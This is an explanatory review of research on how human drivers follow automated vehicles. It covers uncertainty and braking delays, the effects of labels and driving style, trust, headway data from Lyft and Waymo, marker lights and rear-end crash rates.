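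Senders tested how drivers respond to uncertainty on a highway, using a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. According to *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, the view was blocked for 1 to 9 seconds at a time, with glimpses of 0.25 to 1 second in between. When Senders fixed these times and let drivers choose their speed, they drove faster when the blocked periods were shorter. When Senders fixed the speed, between 22 and 60 mph (35 and 97 km/h), and let drivers choose how long to go without seeing, they accepted shorter blocked periods at higher speeds. Both results suggest that drivers try to keep their uncertainty within limits.

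The same reasoning shows why looking away is risky behind a vehicle that may brake without warning. Suppose the following driver looks away from an automated vehicle 30 meters ahead while both travel at 20 m/s, and the automated vehicle could begin braking at up to 4 m/s² at any moment. The gap could be anywhere from 28 to 30 meters after one second, 22 to 30 meters after two, and 12 to 30 meters after three. The range widens with the square of the time, so doubling the length of a glance makes it about four times as wide.

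Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström (2021) found in *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* that the attention driving requires varies with the situation and between drivers. The simulator study *Drivers' Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios* found that people gathered information about the road before looking away, and looked away less often on demanding roads when the interruption would be long. Drivers may also retain some awareness of the road while looking away. One braking model that Bontje and colleagues reviewed fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when looming still counted, at a reduced weight, during glances off the road.

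### Acting to find out more

A driver can also do something about uncertainty, for example by moving over slightly to see past the automated taxi. Active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience, treats such actions and ordinary driving as parts of one choice. In the version that Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, apply to driving, the driver compares possible plans for the next few seconds and selects the one with the lowest expected free energy:

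expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

A plan has high pragmatic value when it is expected to lead to what the driver prefers, such as maintaining speed and avoiding a collision. Its epistemic value is how much it is expected to change the driver's beliefs. In the warning-light example, checking the light has an epistemic value of 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 bits. This value would be lower if sunshine made the light hard to see, because the observation would be less reliable.

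Engström and colleagues simulated a driver approaching a parked vehicle at 10 m/s. When the simulated driver believed there was a 20% chance that a pedestrian would step out from behind it, the car slowed and then sped up once the view was clear. When the car could also move sideways, it shifted left, which showed the driver about a second sooner whether a pedestrian was there. They then set the driver's belief to zero while assuming that the true chance was still 20%. The driver was now less uncertain but drove more dangerously, keeping the car at the same speed and in the middle of the lane.

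A driver behind an automated taxi faces a similar choice. Dropping back is attractive because it adds headway and usually improves the view. However, the simulation had no moving vehicle ahead.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle and keeps to its current plan until enough surprise has accumulated to justify a new one. In a typical run, both cars are travelling at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 seconds when the leading car brakes hard. The simulated driver needs 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. The total of 1.4 seconds is realistic, and across many runs the response times closely followed those in a meta-analysis of human braking.

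The team then gave the simulated driver a single definite prediction instead of a range of predictions. The driver responded slightly more slowly to a braking vehicle ahead, because the earlier version had allowed for the possibility that the vehicle would brake even harder and so reacted sooner. But the driver responded much faster without the uncertainty when an oncoming car swerved into its lane or another car failed to yield at an intersection.

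The difference probably comes from what the driver has to decide. When the vehicle ahead brakes, all the likely possibilities call for the same response, so the driver gains little by waiting to find out which one is true. When an oncoming car may continue across or turn back, the right escape route depends on which it does. A following driver could face either kind of decision. If the only question is how hard to brake, uncertainty may do no harm, but a driver deciding whether to stop behind the automated vehicle or steer around it needs to know where it is going.

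### The price of 0.7 seconds

When uncertainty delays braking, even a short delay can matter. Suppose an automated vehicle and the car 30 meters behind it are both traveling at 20 m/s, and both brake at 6 m/s². Each needs 33.3 meters to stop once its brakes take hold.

A following driver who starts braking 1.0 second after the automated vehicle covers 20 meters in that time and stops with 10 meters to spare. A driver who hesitates and starts after 1.7 seconds covers 34 meters, which is 4 meters more than the gap. The automated vehicle has already stopped when the car reaches it, and the car still has 4 meters of braking to do:

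impact speed = √(2 × 6 × 4) ≈ 6.9 m/s

That is about 25 km/h. The limit is 1.5 seconds, which equals the time headway.

These delays are invented, but the formula from Engström, Liu and colleagues gives a realistic figure for comparison. If the vehicle ahead is 1.8 meters wide and its brake lights come as a surprise, looming reaches 0.05 radians per second after about 1.8 seconds, and the formula predicts a response time of 1.5 seconds. An average attentive driver would narrowly avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but many drivers are slower than average.

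### Does less uncertainty make following safer?

The case for putting lights and displays on automated vehicles often rests on the idea that less uncertainty means safer following. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The signal narrows the following driver's beliefs about the automated vehicle.
2. The narrower belief is correct.
3. A driver with a narrower, correct belief brakes sooner when braking is necessary.
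4. Braking sooner leaves more room.
5. The driver otherwise follows at the same speed and distance as before.

As the warning light example showed, a signal may not reduce a driver's uncertainty on the occasion when it matters. An accurate signal reduces uncertainty on average, across the times when it shows and the times when it does not. The argument does not require it to do so every time, because a driver who moves from "almost certainly a drop-off" to "could well be a fault" has the information they need to slow down.

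A driver can be confident and still be wrong. The simulated driver who was sure that no pedestrian was there drove on at full speed, and a misread display could give someone following an automated vehicle the same false confidence.

Of the links between uncertainty and response, the one from greater driver certainty to an earlier response currently has the weakest support, although the evidence against it comes from simulation. When the vehicle ahead braked, the uncertain simulated driver braked slightly sooner than the one with a single prediction. Accumulation models suggest that the direction of the information matters more than how much certainty it provides. For example, signals meaning "stopping in this lane" and "pulling over" both reduce uncertainty about intention, but the first should lead to earlier braking, while the second may delay it by suggesting that the lane will soon be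 clear.

Arithmetic supports the claim that braking earlier leaves more room between the two cars, provided the initial gap is the same. Early braking can cause other problems, since it gives whoever is behind the following driver less time to react.

The premise that drivers otherwise follow as before could be wrong in two opposite ways. Uncertain drivers may keep more distance out of caution, while confident drivers may follow more closely. Psychologists call the latter behavioral adaptation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by changing how they drive. Senders's drivers did something similar when they drove faster with a better view of the road.

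Either effect could outweigh a faster reaction. At 20 m/s, braking 0.7 seconds sooner shortens the stopping distance by 14 meters, so a driver who then follows 14 meters closer is no safer than before. An uncertain driver who keeps 40 meters back and takes 1.7 seconds to brake stops with 6 meters to spare, whereas a confident driver who follows at 18 meters and takes 1.0 second hits the automated vehicle at 4.9 m/s.

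Uncertainty makes a following driver safer only if it starts early enough for the driver to drop back. Someone who has followed an automated taxi for a mile without knowing how it tends to drive has had time to do so. If the uncertainty starts only when the taxi's brake lights come on, the driver can no longer choose a longer gap, and any hesitation shortens the gap that remains. This is an argument for leaving long-lasting uncertainty alone, or even increasing it, while resolving sudden uncertainty as quickly as possible.

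A signal that appears only when the automated vehicle is stopping seems not to encourage closer following, because the driver has no time to move closer in response. Over months, however, drivers might learn to count on the signal and follow more closely even when it is off. Models cannot determine the size of that effect, so researchers would need to measure headways behind real or simulated automated vehicles.

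## Knowing that the vehicle ahead is automated

Researchers have measured headways behind automated vehicles on test tracks, in simulators and on public roads, and their results disagree. One reason is that an automated vehicle can affect the driver behind in two ways. A driver who believes that the vehicle is automated may follow it differently even if it moves exactly like any other car (a label effect). If the vehicle brakes and accelerates differently from other cars, drivers may also respond to that without suspecting that a computer is driving (a style effect).

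An experiment can isolate the label effect by changing what drivers believe about the vehicle ahead while keeping its motion the same, and the style effect by changing the motion while keeping the belief the same. On public roads the two effects usually occur together, because an automated taxi carries visible sensors and also drives differently from the cars around it. A marker light changes only what drivers believe, so a study of driving style is not evidence for or against fitting one.

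### The same car with and without a label

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) came closest to isolating the effect of labeling a vehicle as automated. Eighteen men drove their own cars along a straight 3 km road in the Netherlands, where they encountered a Toyota Prius. In some runs the Prius had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. The same professional driver drove it in every run. In the labeled runs he held the bottom of the steering wheel, and in the others he held the top, where his hands were easy to see.

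Each participant made a practice run, three runs with the plain Prius and six with the labeled one. In every run, participants followed the car for about a kilometer, or roughly a minute, on a road with a 60 km/h limit. The Prius averaged 52.3 km/h without the label and 53.4 km/h with it. Headways did not differ significantly (p = 0.72). Half of the participants kept a longer headway behind the labeled car, and the other half kept a shorter one.

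The experiment could have missed a small effect. Each car's satellite receiver was accurate to about 4 meters, so the measured gap could be wrong by up to 8 meters, or about half a second at 60 km/h. The participants could also see a person at the wheel of the car ahead, and they had little to react to during a minute at steady speed.

The label did change how participants behaved in front of the Prius. Before each following stretch, the participant waited at the roadside while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out ahead of it. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps when the Prius carried the label. Later in the run, the Prius slowed down and they overtook it. They moved back in front of it with less headway when it was labeled.

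Soni and colleagues attribute the contrast to who is responsible for keeping the distance. Drivers who pull out in front of an automated vehicle rely on it to react, while drivers behind it must react themselves. If this is right, the label mostly affects people who expect the automation to keep them safe, which following drivers have less reason to expect.

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior following an autonomous vehicle*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a real automated vehicle and varied whether drivers could recognize it. Ten drivers made 14 runs each, some at steady speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and some at speeds that varied within that range. When the automated vehicle looked like an ordinary car, the drivers followed it no differently from a human-driven one. When they could tell it was automated, those the researchers called believers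 and skeptics changed their following in opposite directions, while "insensitive" drivers did not change theirs. The researchers concluded that trust in the technology mattered more than how the vehicle drove.

An average can hide responses in opposite directions. If five drivers shorten their time gap by 0.3 seconds and five lengthen it by 0.3 seconds, the mean change is zero although every driver has responded. The even split among Soni's participants might reflect such opposing responses, but random variation would also produce an even split. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing whether each driver shifts in the same direction run after run.

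### A smoother car that nobody had identified

*Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) is the study most often cited as evidence about following automated vehicles, but it tested how people respond to the driving style of the car ahead, not to knowing that it is automated. Nine people each drove the last car in a column of three on a Texas test track. The first car repeated speed profiles recorded on a California freeway. The middle car followed it either as a human driver had in the same recordings or as an automated controller would have.

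Zhang and Talebpour (2024), in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, reanalyzed the data and give the controller's rule. Leaving out its reaction delay and its safety limits, the controller accelerates at:

acceleration = 1.0 × *a* + 0.58 × (*v*₁ − *v*₂) + 0.1 × (*s* − *s*₀)

Here *a* is the acceleration of the car ahead, *v*₁ is its speed, *v*₂ is the automated vehicle's speed, *s* is the gap and *s*₀ is the target gap. Suppose the car ahead is driving at a constant speed, 1 m/s slower than the automated vehicle, and the gap is 5 meters larger than the target. The speed term contributes braking of 0.58 m/s² and the gap term contributes acceleration of 0.5 m/s², so the automated vehicle slows at only 0.08 m/s². It uses up the spare distance instead of braking, and its speed profile is generally smoother than a human driver's.

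Zhang and Talebpour report that the nine drivers did not know what kind of vehicle they were following, so the experiment measured the effect of the vehicle's driving style. Rahmati and colleagues found a significant difference in how people followed and concluded that drivers felt more comfortable behind the automated vehicle. Soni and colleagues summarize the result as shorter headways and smoother driving.

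*Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic* (Mahdinia, Mohammadnazar and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a Texas A&M University dataset with the same nine drivers and five speed profiles, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. Drivers varied their speed and acceleration less behind the automated speed profile. They also matched the speed of the vehicle ahead more closely, which markedly improved time to collision. Lu (2023) similarly concluded from everyday traffic that automated vehicles steadied the cars behind them mainly by keeping their own speed steady.

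Zhang and Talebpour also found that a standard car-following model could not reproduce the change, but a version with random variation for each driver could. That version showed less randomness when drivers followed the automated vehicle. They call this reduced uncertainty, but it is the modeler's uncertainty about what the driver will do. They did not measure how sure the drivers were about the vehicle ahead.

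A lead vehicle that drives more smoothly gives the driver behind fewer reasons to brake, which may be why people are willing to follow it more closely. The shorter gap is safe only while the vehicle keeps driving smoothly. A driver who has followed it for ten minutes has learned not to expect hard braking, and if a sensor fault or a false detection makes it brake hard, the driver has less room than usual to respond.

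The Texas drivers responded to an automated vehicle they could not recognize, but Zhao's drivers did not. Traffic conditions may explain the difference, because the Texas column reproduced uneven freeway traffic, which the controller could smooth out, while some of Zhao's runs were at constant speed. Chance could also explain it, since one study had ten drivers and the other had nine.

### Trust and preconceptions

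Zhao's comparison of believers and skeptics suggests that trust moderates the label effect, meaning that it changes the effect's size or direction. But the researchers sorted drivers into these groups by how they had followed the two kinds of vehicle, so the sorting itself produced part of the difference in following between the groups. A stronger test would measure trust separately and then check whether it predicts headway.

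Soni and colleagues asked for trust ratings after every run. Participants who gave the labeled Prius higher ratings tended to accept smaller gaps in front of it, with correlations of −0.34 among the more aggressive drivers and −0.37 among the less aggressive ones. The less aggressive drivers showed almost the same correlation for the plain Prius (−0.32), so some of the relationship probably reflects trust in other vehicles generally. Trust ratings did not differ between the labeled and plain Prius, and the correlations concern pulling out in front of the car, not following it.

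The same experiment tested the effect of preconceptions. Before their last three labeled runs, participants read a short text about the self-driving car. In one version, the car avoided risks, detected everything around it and predicted other road users accurately. In the other, it could not always detect its surroundings, which sometimes led to unsafe situations.

Drivers who read the favorable text rated their trust at 8.4 afterwards, up from 7.9. The average gap they would accept when pulling out fell from 8.8 seconds to 7.6. After overtaking, they moved back in with 1.3 seconds of headway, compared with 1.7 seconds in labeled runs without text. The warning had no significant effect on behavior or trust. Participants explained that a person was at the wheel in case something went wrong, and that the road was simple.

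Reassurance changed behavior in this experiment and warnings did not, which would be worrying if it were true generally. But the groups had only eight or nine members, and in an earlier experiment with cyclists, which Soni and colleagues cite, those who had read negative information did yield to an automated car more often. The warning may have been easy to dismiss because the Prius had a driver.

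Drivers who trust automated vehicles may still follow them at different distances. One driver who hears that automated vehicles are very safe may conclude that they never do anything sudden, and follow more closely. Another may conclude that they brake for hazards a human driver would miss, and leave more room. Both would score high on a trust questionnaire, so researchers who want to predict headway need to ask what drivers expect the vehicle to do, as well as how much they trust it.

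The largest experiment varied appearance and driving style separately. Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) had 160 people drive in a simulator among automated vehicles that were either cautious or aggressive and either recognizable or not. The route, which Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, describe for what appears to be the same experiment, was a 12 km two-lane highway with limits of 100 and 130 km/h. Participants' average headways were shorter than in traffic without automated vehicles:

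| Share of automated vehicles | Change with aggressive ones | Change with cautious ones |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −11.1% | −9.9% |
| 50% | −8.6% | −16.6% |
| 75% | −13.2% | −17.3% |

For a driver who normally follows 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, a 17.3% reduction is about 0.26 seconds, or 5 meters at 20 m/s. That driver would have to brake a quarter of a second sooner to be as safe as before.

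Drivers sometimes copy the spacing around them. Soni and colleagues cite British simulator work in which people beside a column of closely spaced automated vehicles shortened their own headways. Copying cannot fully explain the results here, because cautious automated vehicles led to the larger reductions in headway at the two higher shares of automated traffic. Participants also matched the speed of the vehicle ahead 4.5% to 6.2% better, whatever the automated vehicles' driving style or appearance. In a statistical model of the data, recognizability and a general tendency to trust appeared to affect headway through stress and comfort. The participants' average age was under 26, and most conditions represented a future in which at least half of traffic is automated.

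Zong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making of drivers following autonomous vehicles*, combined data from a questionnaire and a field test in a Bayesian network. In such a network, the probability of each variable depends on the variables linked to it, so researchers can set one and calculate how the others should change. The network covered drivers' choices of gap and rate of speed change during both acceleration and deceleration. Most drivers made gentler choices behind an automated vehicle than behind a human-driven one. Habits of speeding and honking had distinct effects on choices behind automated vehicles, which suggests that a driver's general style shapes the response in addition to any opinion about the technology.

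### Headways on public roads

Automated vehicles record the traffic around them, including the vehicles behind them. Lyft and Waymo have published such recordings. They include far more drivers than any test-track study, but they don't show what those drivers believed.

Zhang, Masoud and Masoud (2023), in *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, used data from Lyft's 23 automated vehicles, which drove a fixed route in Palo Alto, California, in 2019 and 2020. Human drivers kept a median headway of 1.38 seconds behind an automated vehicle and 2.48 seconds behind a human-driven one. At 15 m/s the difference is more than 16 meters, much larger than most other studies suggest.

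There are reasons to doubt that figure. Some of the comparison data came from other California roads, including two freeways, and dated from 2005 and 2006. The team also had to guess when a driver had noticed that the vehicle ahead was automated. If the driver's headway changed and no change in the automated vehicle's speed 0.5 to 1 second earlier could explain it, they assumed that the driver had just noticed and discarded the data from before that moment. If they found no such change in headway, they assumed that the driver had known all along. But a driver may also change headway because of a queue, a turn or a glance at a phone.

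*Characterizing Heterogeneous Car-Following Behaviors of Human Drivers in Mixed Traffic* (Sun, Huang and He, 2024) compares 19,754 episodes of drivers following Lyft's automated vehicles with 22,840 episodes of drivers following human-driven ones from the same dataset. It sorts the drivers into four styles by speed, headway and acceleration. At low speed, the odds of a driver being in the group with long headways (over 4 seconds on average) rather than the group that followed more closely were a third as high behind an automated vehicle as behind a human-driven one.

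In all four groups, drivers' minimum time to collision was lower behind automated vehicles than behind human-driven ones. The difference was greatest among those who followed closely at low speed. For a driver in that group, a minimum of 5 seconds behind a human-driven vehicle would correspond to about 4.1 seconds behind an automated one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether drivers treated automated vehicles differently or only responded to a different pattern of speeds.

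Three teams have analyzed Waymo's recordings and got three different results for headway. In *Sharing the Road*, Huang, Wen and colleagues compared 229 episodes of drivers following automated vehicles on highways with 1,246 episodes of drivers following human-driven ones. Drivers left less time behind automated vehicles than behind human-driven ones when the vehicle ahead was traveling below 45 km/h, and more time when it was traveling above 85 km/h. Their fitted lines give gaps of about 1.6 seconds behind an automated vehicle and 1.8 behind a human-driven one at 30 km/h, and about 2.0 and 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may be curious about automated vehicles and feel in control when following one closely at low speed.

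Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, used a part of the Waymo data that comes mostly from city streets, with 274 and 1,032 pairs of vehicles. They found no significant difference in headway, but more dangerous moments behind automated vehicles. Time to collision was under 2 seconds and the following car needed to brake harder than 3.35 m/s² to avoid a crash in 0.28% of readings behind automated vehicles, compared with 0.19% behind human drivers.

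The third analysis shows how easily grouping drivers can mislead. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He classified most of the drivers behind another vehicle as aggressive or non-aggressive. Both groups kept longer average headways behind automated vehicles than behind human-driven ones: 2.24 seconds compared with 1.98 for aggressive drivers, and 2.75 compared with 2.69 for non-aggressive drivers. But 56% of the drivers behind automated vehicles were classified as aggressive, compared with 29% behind human-driven vehicles. When the groups are combined, the averages are nearly the same, at 2.46 seconds behind automated vehicles and 2.48 behind human-driven ones. Wen and colleagues formed the groups separately for each kind of leading vehicle, so "aggressive" does not mean quite the same thing in both sets.

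### Why the results differ

| Study | Could drivers tell? | Did the vehicle's motion differ? | Distance kept behind the automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and colleagues | Yes | No | No significant difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Possibly | Depended on the driver |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | Possibly | No significant difference |
| Rahmati and colleagues | No | Yes, smoother | Shorter |
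| Saljoqi and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Shorter |
| Zhang and colleagues (Lyft) | Probably | Not controlled | Shorter |
| Huang and colleagues (Waymo, highways) | Probably | Not controlled | Shorter at low speed, longer at high speed |
| Hu and colleagues (Waymo, mostly city) | Probably | Not controlled | No significant difference |

Speed explains some of the disagreement. As Huang and colleagues point out, the leading vehicle stayed below 40 km/h in the Texas data and below 60 km/h in Zhao's experiment. At those speeds, people in Huang's data followed automated vehicles about as closely as human-driven ones, or more closely. A driver who follows closely at 30 km/h risks a dented bumper, and may be more careful at 100 km/h. The Italian simulator results do not fit this explanation, because headways shrank on a fast highway. But nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and the simulated automated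 vehicles were far more numerous than Waymo's.

Road data also have a selection problem. Huang and colleagues kept only episodes in which one car followed another for at least 15 seconds without changing lanes, which excludes drivers who recognize an automated vehicle and promptly overtake it. The remaining drivers may be unusually patient, or they may be unable to overtake and following closely.

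The automated vehicle's caution might also contribute. Hu and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles left longer headways than human drivers did and responded more slowly to changes in the traffic ahead. A driver behind such a vehicle sees open road ahead of it and may follow more closely out of impatience, whether or not the vehicle is labelled as automated.

On public roads, the findings on time to collision are more consistent than those on headway. Time to collision was shorter behind automated vehicles in the Lyft data and in both Waymo analyses that measured it, though in Huang's analysis this held only above 38 km/h. It was longer on the Texas test track. Two of the three road analyses share authors, who suggest that real automated vehicles change speed in ways drivers find hard to anticipate. If so, the following driver's main problem is misjudging what the vehicle will do next, which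 knowing that it is automated does not solve.

### What a marker light adds

Some robotaxis have visible sensors and also signal when the system is driving. Pony.ai, for example, has operated automated vehicles with a rooftop light for this purpose. Such a light matters more on a private car, which is harder to recognize as automated.

SAE International's recommended practice J3134 describes a blue-green lamp to show that a vehicle is driving itself. The practice is voluntary unless a law or regulation adopts it, and road authorities decide which colored lights a car may show. Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lights for its Level 3 system. California's approval covered test vehicles for an initial two years, and Nevada's covered production cars from model year 2026. The company has since pulled back from Level 3, so other drivers have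 had little chance to become familiar with the light.

The light stays on during a request to intervene, and would stay on during a minimal risk maneuver, because the system is still driving in both cases. When the light is off, a person may be driving, the light may have failed, or the car may never have had one. Only a following driver who had noticed that the light was on can tell that it has gone out and infer that the user has probably just taken over.

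If carmakers also used the light for Level 2 assistance, a following driver could not tell from it whether anyone in the car ahead was supposed to be watching the road.

### The case for and against marking

Supporters of marking automated vehicles argue that drivers need to know a car is automated to form correct expectations of it. Someone who has followed many marked cars could learn that they keep to the speed limit, leave long gaps and sometimes brake for no visible reason. Without a mark, the driver cannot connect those experiences, because the cars seem to be ordinary ones behaving oddly. This is a good argument, but it concerns learning over months, which the existing experiments cannot test because they last minutes or hours.

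The short-term evidence does not show that knowing the vehicle ahead is automated makes following better or worse. According to Soni and colleagues, a 2020 study of simulated highway driving by Fuest and colleagues found no difference in participants' driving or reports when automated vehicles were marked as such. Together with the Dutch field test, this suggests that a label alone has little effect on the average driver's headway. These results don't rule out opposite effects on believers in the technology and skeptics.

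Marking also helps establish who is responsible for the driving. Mercedes-Benz argued that police could tell from the light whether the person inside was allowed to do something other than drive. Other road users could later report that the system had been on. This benefit does not depend on drivers changing how they follow the vehicle. After a rear-end collision, however, the vehicle's records should be better evidence than a witness's memory of a small light.

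The main argument against marking is that people may take advantage of vehicles they expect to give way. The evidence for this is stronger, but it mostly concerns drivers who pull in front of the automated vehicle. Soni's participants accepted smaller gaps ahead of the labeled Prius. The same paper cites a German simulator study with 17 participants in which drivers under time pressure were more willing to pull out in front of an automated vehicle than a human-driven one. The following driver can still suffer, because when somebody cuts in ahead of a marked vehicle and forces it to brake, the driver behind has to respond.

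A label could also encourage misplaced trust. Soni's participants who followed the Prius before overtaking it left less headway when they moved back in as they encountered the labeled car more often (a correlation of −0.51). Practice on the same stretch of road might explain some of this decrease. The favorable text also shortened this headway, which suggests that advertising for automated vehicles could affect how much room people leave around labeled ones.

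Zong and colleagues recommend helping drivers to recognize automated vehicles, but they also recommend building the sensors into the body so that the vehicles look like any other. Recognition might help drivers who give automated vehicles more room because of how they brake, while disguise might prevent other drivers from crowding a vehicle because they can see it is automated. A vehicle cannot be both recognizable and disguised, and which is better depends on how many drivers of each kind there are. Zhao's study had ten participants, far too few to show how common each kind is.

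Even a driver who interprets the light correctly learns little about what the vehicle will do in the next few seconds. Suppose that 1 in 50 slowdowns by automated vehicles ends in a stop in the lane, compared with 1 in 200 for human-driven cars. Recognizing the light should make the following driver somewhat more careful from the start, because a stop is four times as likely as behind a human driver. But the light looks the same before the one stop as before the other 49 slowdowns, so when the vehicle begins to brake, the chance of a stop is still 2%. To tell whether the vehicle will stop, the driver has to watch how it moves or receive a signal that changes with its planned maneuver.

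## Inferring what the vehicle will do from how it moves

Drivers make sense of another vehicle's movements by looking for something on the road that would explain them. Suppose an automated taxi is traveling through a city at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and begins to brake steadily at 2 m/s². If it keeps braking at that rate, it will stop after:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 14² ÷ (2 × 2) = 49 meters

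An experienced driver can judge roughly where a braking car will end up without calculating it. If there is a red light about 50 meters ahead, the braking makes sense and the following driver can prepare to stop. If there is a side street instead, the taxi may be about to turn, perhaps at 6 m/s. Its movement can be identical in both cases for the first four seconds and 40 meters, so the following driver has to use the surroundings and the indicator to tell whether it will stop or turn.

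Lane position helps a following driver predict the direction of a maneuver. A car that drifts toward the curb as it slows is probably going to turn or pull over, while one that stays in the middle of the lane may well stop there. An automated vehicle that holds the center of its lane until the maneuver begins gives less warning.

When a car slows, speeds up and slows again, its driver is often looking for an address. An automated vehicle may move the same way because its software's prediction about a pedestrian keeps changing. Dropping back is sensible in both cases, but a following driver who thinks someone is looking for an address may wrongly expect the vehicle to pull over.

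Creeping is easier to misread. A car that inches forward at a junction normally pulls out a moment later, so the driver behind gets ready to go too and looks left for traffic. Suppose the automated vehicle stops again just as the following driver, 2 meters behind, pulls away at 1.5 m/s². If the driver doesn't notice, the cars collide after 1.6 seconds at about 9 km/h, and a look at the cross traffic can easily last that long.

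### Stops with no visible reason

Drivers also use movement to communicate. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, explains in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that people sometimes drive slowly or quickly to show their intentions, and that computers struggle with this kind of exchange. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Brown describes how road users combine movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests.

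Such exchanges are often between the vehicle and someone other than the following driver. When a taxi slows to let a pedestrian cross, for example, the driver behind may not be able to see the pedestrian.

For "The Halting Problem", Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied real encounters in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars, examining individual sequences closely (University of Copenhagen, 2023). *Driverless cars*, the original version of Brown's article, published in The Conversation, describes how these cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they encounter a perceived problem. The driver behind then has to deal with an obstacle that appeared for no obvious reason, even though stopping may seem the cautious choice for the vehicle.

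The videos show that such stops happen, but not how often, because people choose what to film and upload. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) add in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that such observations lack fine detail about how the vehicles moved and what the human drivers perceived. When a video shows a driver braking late, for example, viewers cannot establish whether the driver misjudged the car ahead or was looking elsewhere.

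Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reprints Waymo's account of a collision. One of its taxis was waiting at a red light with a pickup truck behind it. When the light turned green and the traffic ahead moved off, the taxi went forward a short distance, then stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby. The pickup moved forward and hit the taxi, whose passenger reported a minor injury.

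A human driver who heard a siren might also have stopped. But the green light, the departing traffic and the taxi's first movement suggested that the taxi would keep going. The pickup's driver could have avoided the crash by watching the taxi until it was well clear, as drivers should, but many people look past the car in front once it has started to move.

Simulators let researchers repeat an encounter under controlled conditions. In *Human driver reaction to L3 vehicles in mixed traffic*, Stange, Kühn and Vollrath (2020) used one to study how people react to Level 3 vehicles on a motorway, because most drivers had no experience of them. Motorways have no traffic lights or crosswalks from which drivers could tell why a car is slowing, so they depend more on traffic and the car's motion. The German Research Foundation's *Behavioral Reactions and Adaptations of Manual Drivers in Mixed Traffic*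 describes a follow-up project that Vanessa Schmidt and Vollrath began in 2023. This longitudinal project follows the same people over time, so it can show whether their reactions change with experience.

Scarì and colleagues point out that the "automated" vehicles in most simulator studies follow a preset program and do not respond to the participant. This helps research on following because every participant meets exactly the same braking. But a preset vehicle cannot brake in response to the following driver's approach, as has happened on public roads.

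### How often people drive into automated vehicles

If drivers find automated vehicles hard to predict, they should rear-end them more often than they rear-end other cars. US crash reports seem at first to support this. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, NHTSA's Wiacek (2026) examined 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, the other vehicle ran into the automated one.

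That percentage does not show that such crashes are frequent. In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one hits the other, so human drivers as a group are the ones hit half the time. An automated fleet can reach 97% either because people often run into it or because it almost never runs into anyone else.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar imbalance in more serious crashes, those with a clear injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. From 2021 to 2024, driverless vehicles rear-ended another vehicle in only 12 such crashes for every 100 in which they were rear-ended. Neither Wiacek nor Jang used mileage, so their figures cannot separate the two explanations.

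Three comparisons do include mileage. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) used reports from companies testing automated vehicles in California. The comparison group was people whose own cars researchers had fitted with cameras and sensors. The group's results were weighted to match the ages of American drivers.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in the same urban areas. They read Waymo's crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo's own latest comparison runs to June 2026, and its front-to-rear total includes both crashes in which its vehicles hit the vehicle ahead and those in which they were hit from behind.

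| Source | Crashes of automated vehicles | Exposure | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiacek | 446 rear-end crashes, 2021–2025 | No mileage | None | Other vehicle did the hitting in 97% |
| Goodall | 113 hit from behind, 2014–2020 | About 6.6 million test miles | Drivers in instrumented cars, about 35 million miles | 17.2 compared with 3.6 per million miles |
| Teoh and colleagues | 13 hit from behind in two-vehicle crashes, 2021–2024 | About 50 million driverless miles | Police-reported crashes, about 222 billion miles | 0.26 compared with 0.43 per million miles |
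| Waymo | 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, to June 2026 | 271.3 million driverless miles | Human crash rates, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 88 compared with 169 expected |

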